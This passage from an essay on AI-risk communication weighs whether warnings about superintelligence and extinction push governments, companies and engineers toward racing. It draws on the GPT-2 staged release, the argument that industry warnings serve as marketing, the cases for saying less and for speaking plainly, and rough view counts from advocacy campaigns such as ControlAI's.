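The figures are invented, but some of the pattern doesn't depend on them. If a rival is certain to build superintelligence, *p* is 1 and the term for catastrophe is the same on both sides, so it cancels. Building then looks better whenever there is any chance of control and the government would rather win than lose, however bad the catastrophe would be. Adding "it is coming anyway" to a warning is therefore dangerous, because it removes the reason to abstain.

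This also suggests why Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty "seems fanciful". He argued that any government that took the danger seriously would also see that military dominance was at stake, and would cheat. That is plausible if the winner can probably control what it builds, but two governments that both thought control impossible would not expect to gain dominance by cheating. Much of the disagreement about whether warnings start races is therefore about whether the winner could control its AI.

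The calculation fits governments and leading companies better than it fits an engineer, who has little influence over whether anybody builds superintelligence and may care more about pay and interesting work. It also assumes that both sides are equally likely to lose control. Careful builders think they are less likely to lose control than their rivals, which makes building look even better to them.

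Yudkowsky and Soares's message has its own weakness, because people may believe only half of it. A reader might accept that superintelligence is near and very powerful but think that good engineers could control it. That reader moves from the bottom row of the table to near the top. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, is the only one of the book's endorsers documented as believing half the message, and he didn't react this way. He wrote that he was sceptical about extinction but that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. But he wasn't looking to found an AI company, and a 25-year-old with venture capital might reason differently.

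In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five colleagues offered a milder version of "it is coming anyway". Axios reports that they think people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. This gives an engineer a reason not to build it, because even a temporary delay has value. Spreading power would also reduce the reward for being first, but it might increase the number of places that hire builders.

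Some claims about inevitability could be true only because people repeat them. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in March 2025 that AI's move into national security was not inevitable, and called the claim of inevitability a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who warn about AI can't leave out a race that is really happening, but they can say how sure they are that it will continue.

### When the company gives the warning

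In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but released only a small version because it was worried about misuse. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual because researchers usually shared their models. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI switched in May to a "staged release" of increasingly large versions. By August it had released a version half the size of the full model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), evidence of malicious use could still have changed the plan. OpenAI released the full model in November.

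People disagreed from the start about OpenAI's motives for withholding GPT-2. CSET recounts that many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately seeking media attention, while people in AI policy mostly approved. Academics who worked on language told Howard's readers that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. If they were right, the warning made an ordinary model look powerful. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) describes the theory that OpenAI expected more coverage for a story about dangerous AI, and notes that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model.

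This doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere. Any organisation that wants to start a public discussion will talk to journalists, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes the episode as a test case for developers of more powerful models. It also mentions that others had released larger language models since August. So OpenAI's caution didn't stop other groups from building, but nobody has shown that it encouraged them, and they may have begun before they heard of GPT-2.

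The charge that such warnings are advertising came up again in 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. "Doomsaying is great marketing," the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark. He thought most of the signatories were genuinely worried, but that their warning also made AI seem to have enormous potential. A business may then fear being left behind without AI, and a government may decide it should not let China get there first. He also suspected that companies would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than pay to fix present harms such as bias and errors.

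Some people go further and say that the heads of AI companies invented the danger to hype their products. Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered them in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (World Spirit Sock Puppet, 2026). She wrote to Yudkowsky in 2008 to ask why he thought AI risk deserved his time. In 2009 she stayed with the people who worried about it, about twenty of them in the South Bay, near San Francisco. The first of these companies, DeepMind, opened the following year. When her team first surveyed AI researchers, in 2016, the median respondent already gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

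Grace's dates show where the idea came from, but not how companies use it now. One of her readers agreed that nobody had invented AI risk as hype, but could not "immediately say no" to the suggestion that companies use it that way. The reader argued that danger is a convenient subject for a chief executive because talking about it doesn't sound self-serving but still implies that AI is worth the investment. If such talk only hurt the industry, most of its leaders would probably dismiss the danger.

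The same reader offered a good alternative explanation. People who think AI will be enormously important are more likely both to found AI companies and to worry about AI, so sincere founders would talk about danger just as often as cynical ones. How companies act when heeding a warning would hurt their business is better evidence of their motives. Calo found it telling that Altman signed the statement and also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if its rules were too burdensome. A company that supports binding limits on its own most profitable models would be harder to accuse of advertising.

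A company also loses revenue by withholding a strong model if customers would have paid for it. Calling the model too dangerous to sell may impress investors, but the company is also telling governments that it fears its own system, which a company would not normally want to advertise.

Warnings from AI companies that are hiring seem the most likely to turn worried engineers into builders, although nobody has tested this. Frightening messages usually need to show people something they can do about the danger, and a job offer does that. A philosopher who says that AI may kill everyone leaves a worried engineer to work out what to do. A company's warning can attract people whether it is sincere or cynical, so motive matters less for recruitment than one might think.

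Customers and voters may react differently. Young people were unimpressed by tobacco companies' advertisements against smoking, and many now distrust AI companies too. An AI company's warning about itself will probably not persuade an engineer who distrusts these companies to work there.

### The case for saying less

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an early AI safety field that preferred to work quietly with researchers, executives and officials, partly because public interest might start a race. The article argues that this fear was reasonable, since *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Altman seems to have wanted to build AGI before he read the book, but it may well have made the project look more urgent.

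Bostrom's work contains two more reasons for quiet. In *Superintelligence*, he observes that a few activists can probably affect the outcome more while governments and other big players ignore the subject. Besides attention hazards, his 2011 paper describes the risk that a vivid description will provoke reactions that dry prose would not, so a cautious writer could also choose to write drily.

Dull warnings reach fewer people. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of them flopped when its title mentioned blackmail. He replaced the word with "murder", and the video then got 10 million views. Dry writing may recruit fewer builders mainly because fewer people read it, in which case it also deters fewer people from building dangerous AI and persuades fewer voters.

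*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, September 2025) made a separate case against mass campaigns. Leicht argued that a popular movement needs a simple, fixed demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing. If a movement had formed around rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, those rules would already be out of date. People also can't see extinction risk fall the way they can see road deaths fall, so a movement would have trouble telling whether it was succeeding. Its members might drift toward more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies.

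Leicht also feared that organised campaigning would spoil support that already existed. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip out a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so partly because they believed the opposition to the ban was spontaneous. If wealthy donors had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. He would prefer small groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as artists or young people.

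Some of this has come true. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. In 2026 people as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders supported a joint declaration on AI, but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its worst fears. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found that striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity have little in common.

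But Leicht is arguing about politics, and his essay gives no reason to think a mass movement would attract builders. He doesn't recommend silence either, since he wants experts to keep talking to governments. Expert warnings may be more likely than protests to attract builders, because the officials, executives and researchers who hear them include most of the people who could start or fund an AI project, and very few of those people are in a protest crowd.

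### The case for speaking plainly

Soares thinks people who fear extinction should say so instead of talking about milder dangers such as deepfakes or terrorists with chatbots. He argues that listeners notice when someone isn't saying what he thinks, that rules for deepfakes won't prevent superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually. He also thinks hiding the fear is unnecessary. At one dinner, a guest brought up AI's usefulness to terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

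His best evidence is the advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement, and one had no time. Other groups were less encouraging, according to MIRI's post. Few of the celebrities they wrote to responded. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some officials praised the book in private. This is decent evidence that serious people don't laugh at blunt warnings, but very little evidence of how builders react to them.

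Soares also describes a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because paperwork makes no sense as a response to the threat of extinction. He concedes that the veto fits both views.

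Warning plainly about extinction may also recruit fewer builders than milder messages do. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence but talks instead about falling behind China, or about terrorists getting AI first, describes a contest that a careful builder could win. Nobody wins if superintelligence causes extinction, so a person who leaves that out to seem reasonable may remove the part of the message that would deter builders. This is an inference too, but a fairly strong one.

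People also have a claim to know about a danger that could kill them, particularly when others are creating it for profit. A doctor can't hide a treatment's risks just because a few patients might find them exciting. The claim has limits. Nobody has a right to the recipe for a lethal virus, and most people accept that governments keep some secrets. But a risk warning contains no recipe, and a government that limited AI without explaining why would be asking for a great deal of trust. Warnings can satisfy the right to know by describing the danger and its likely causes, without telling a thrilling story about ruling the world.

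Silence would also have political drawbacks. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, an organiser for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the constituencies that take part will shape the law. If he is right, worried people who say nothing will leave AI companies to describe the problem.

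AI companies will keep talking about AGI even if people worried about its dangers stop. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and Altman was promising a "glorious future". Ambitious people will hear about the potential rewards anyway, so silence would only keep them from hearing about the dangers. A sudden silence might also attract notice, as it did when American journals stopped printing papers on fission.

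### What a warning could add in 2010, and what it adds now

Silence had a better chance of working in 2010, when very few people took AGI seriously and the group Grace had met the year before could fit in one room. If they had all agreed to say nothing in public, they might have kept the idea from some future funders and founders. But Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and many novelists had already written about superhuman machines, and the enthusiasts would have kept talking with nobody to contradict them.

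In those years, a talented person could learn from a warning that AI was important. A warning could also lead someone to start a company, which then took only a few million dollars. More than a billion people now use AI, so hardly anyone needs a warning to notice it. Someone who decides to build it today will usually have to join an existing company, because training a frontier model costs so much. Warnings published now are therefore less likely to attract people by drawing their attention to AI, and the people they do attract are more likely to be replaceable employees.

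The warning that AI might cause human extinction has spread much less widely than AI itself. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public", and research by the Seismic Foundation found that people rank extinction lowest among their worries about AI. A person who uses a chatbot every day already knows that AI is powerful, but may never have heard a serious argument that it could kill everyone. A warning therefore adds much more to that person's fear of AI than to their attraction to it, whereas in 2010 it would have added a lot to both.

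Some warnings can still draw attention to facts that encourage people to build dangerous AI. A government that uses AI every day may not know that a rival expects superintelligence within two years, and an investor may not know which company is ahead. Dates and rankings are the parts of a warning most likely to be new to these readers, and they also make AI look like a race. Writers who don't need them to make their point could leave them out.

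Recent campaigns have mostly aimed at people who will never build AI. ControlAI's own videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. It then paid established creators; one collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, has funded 30 projects. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks, during which they had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society.

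Suppose that each of ControlAI's 3.4 million views came from a different person, and that one viewer in 2,000 could get a job building frontier AI. If the videos recruited 2% of those 1,700 potential builders and deterred 1%, they would add a net 17 builders. If one in 1,000 of the other viewers wrote to a politician, there would be about 3,400 letters. Nobody knows whether the letters would do more good than the builders would do harm, but for an audience like this the political effect seems likely to be larger, unless one of the recruits founds an AI company.

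Choosing the audience carefully could reduce even that risk. People who watch science programmes are probably more likely than average to become engineers, so SciShow may have been one of the riskier places to advertise. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, talks about AI on TikTok, mainly about how it affects jobs. About 70% of her followers are women, and many live in Britain or East Africa. Few of them are likely to apply to OpenAI, but they can vote, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from people who worry about AI. Computer science students at Stanford are almost the opposite audience, and a lecture about decisive strategic advantage would be the warning most likely to tempt them into building AI.
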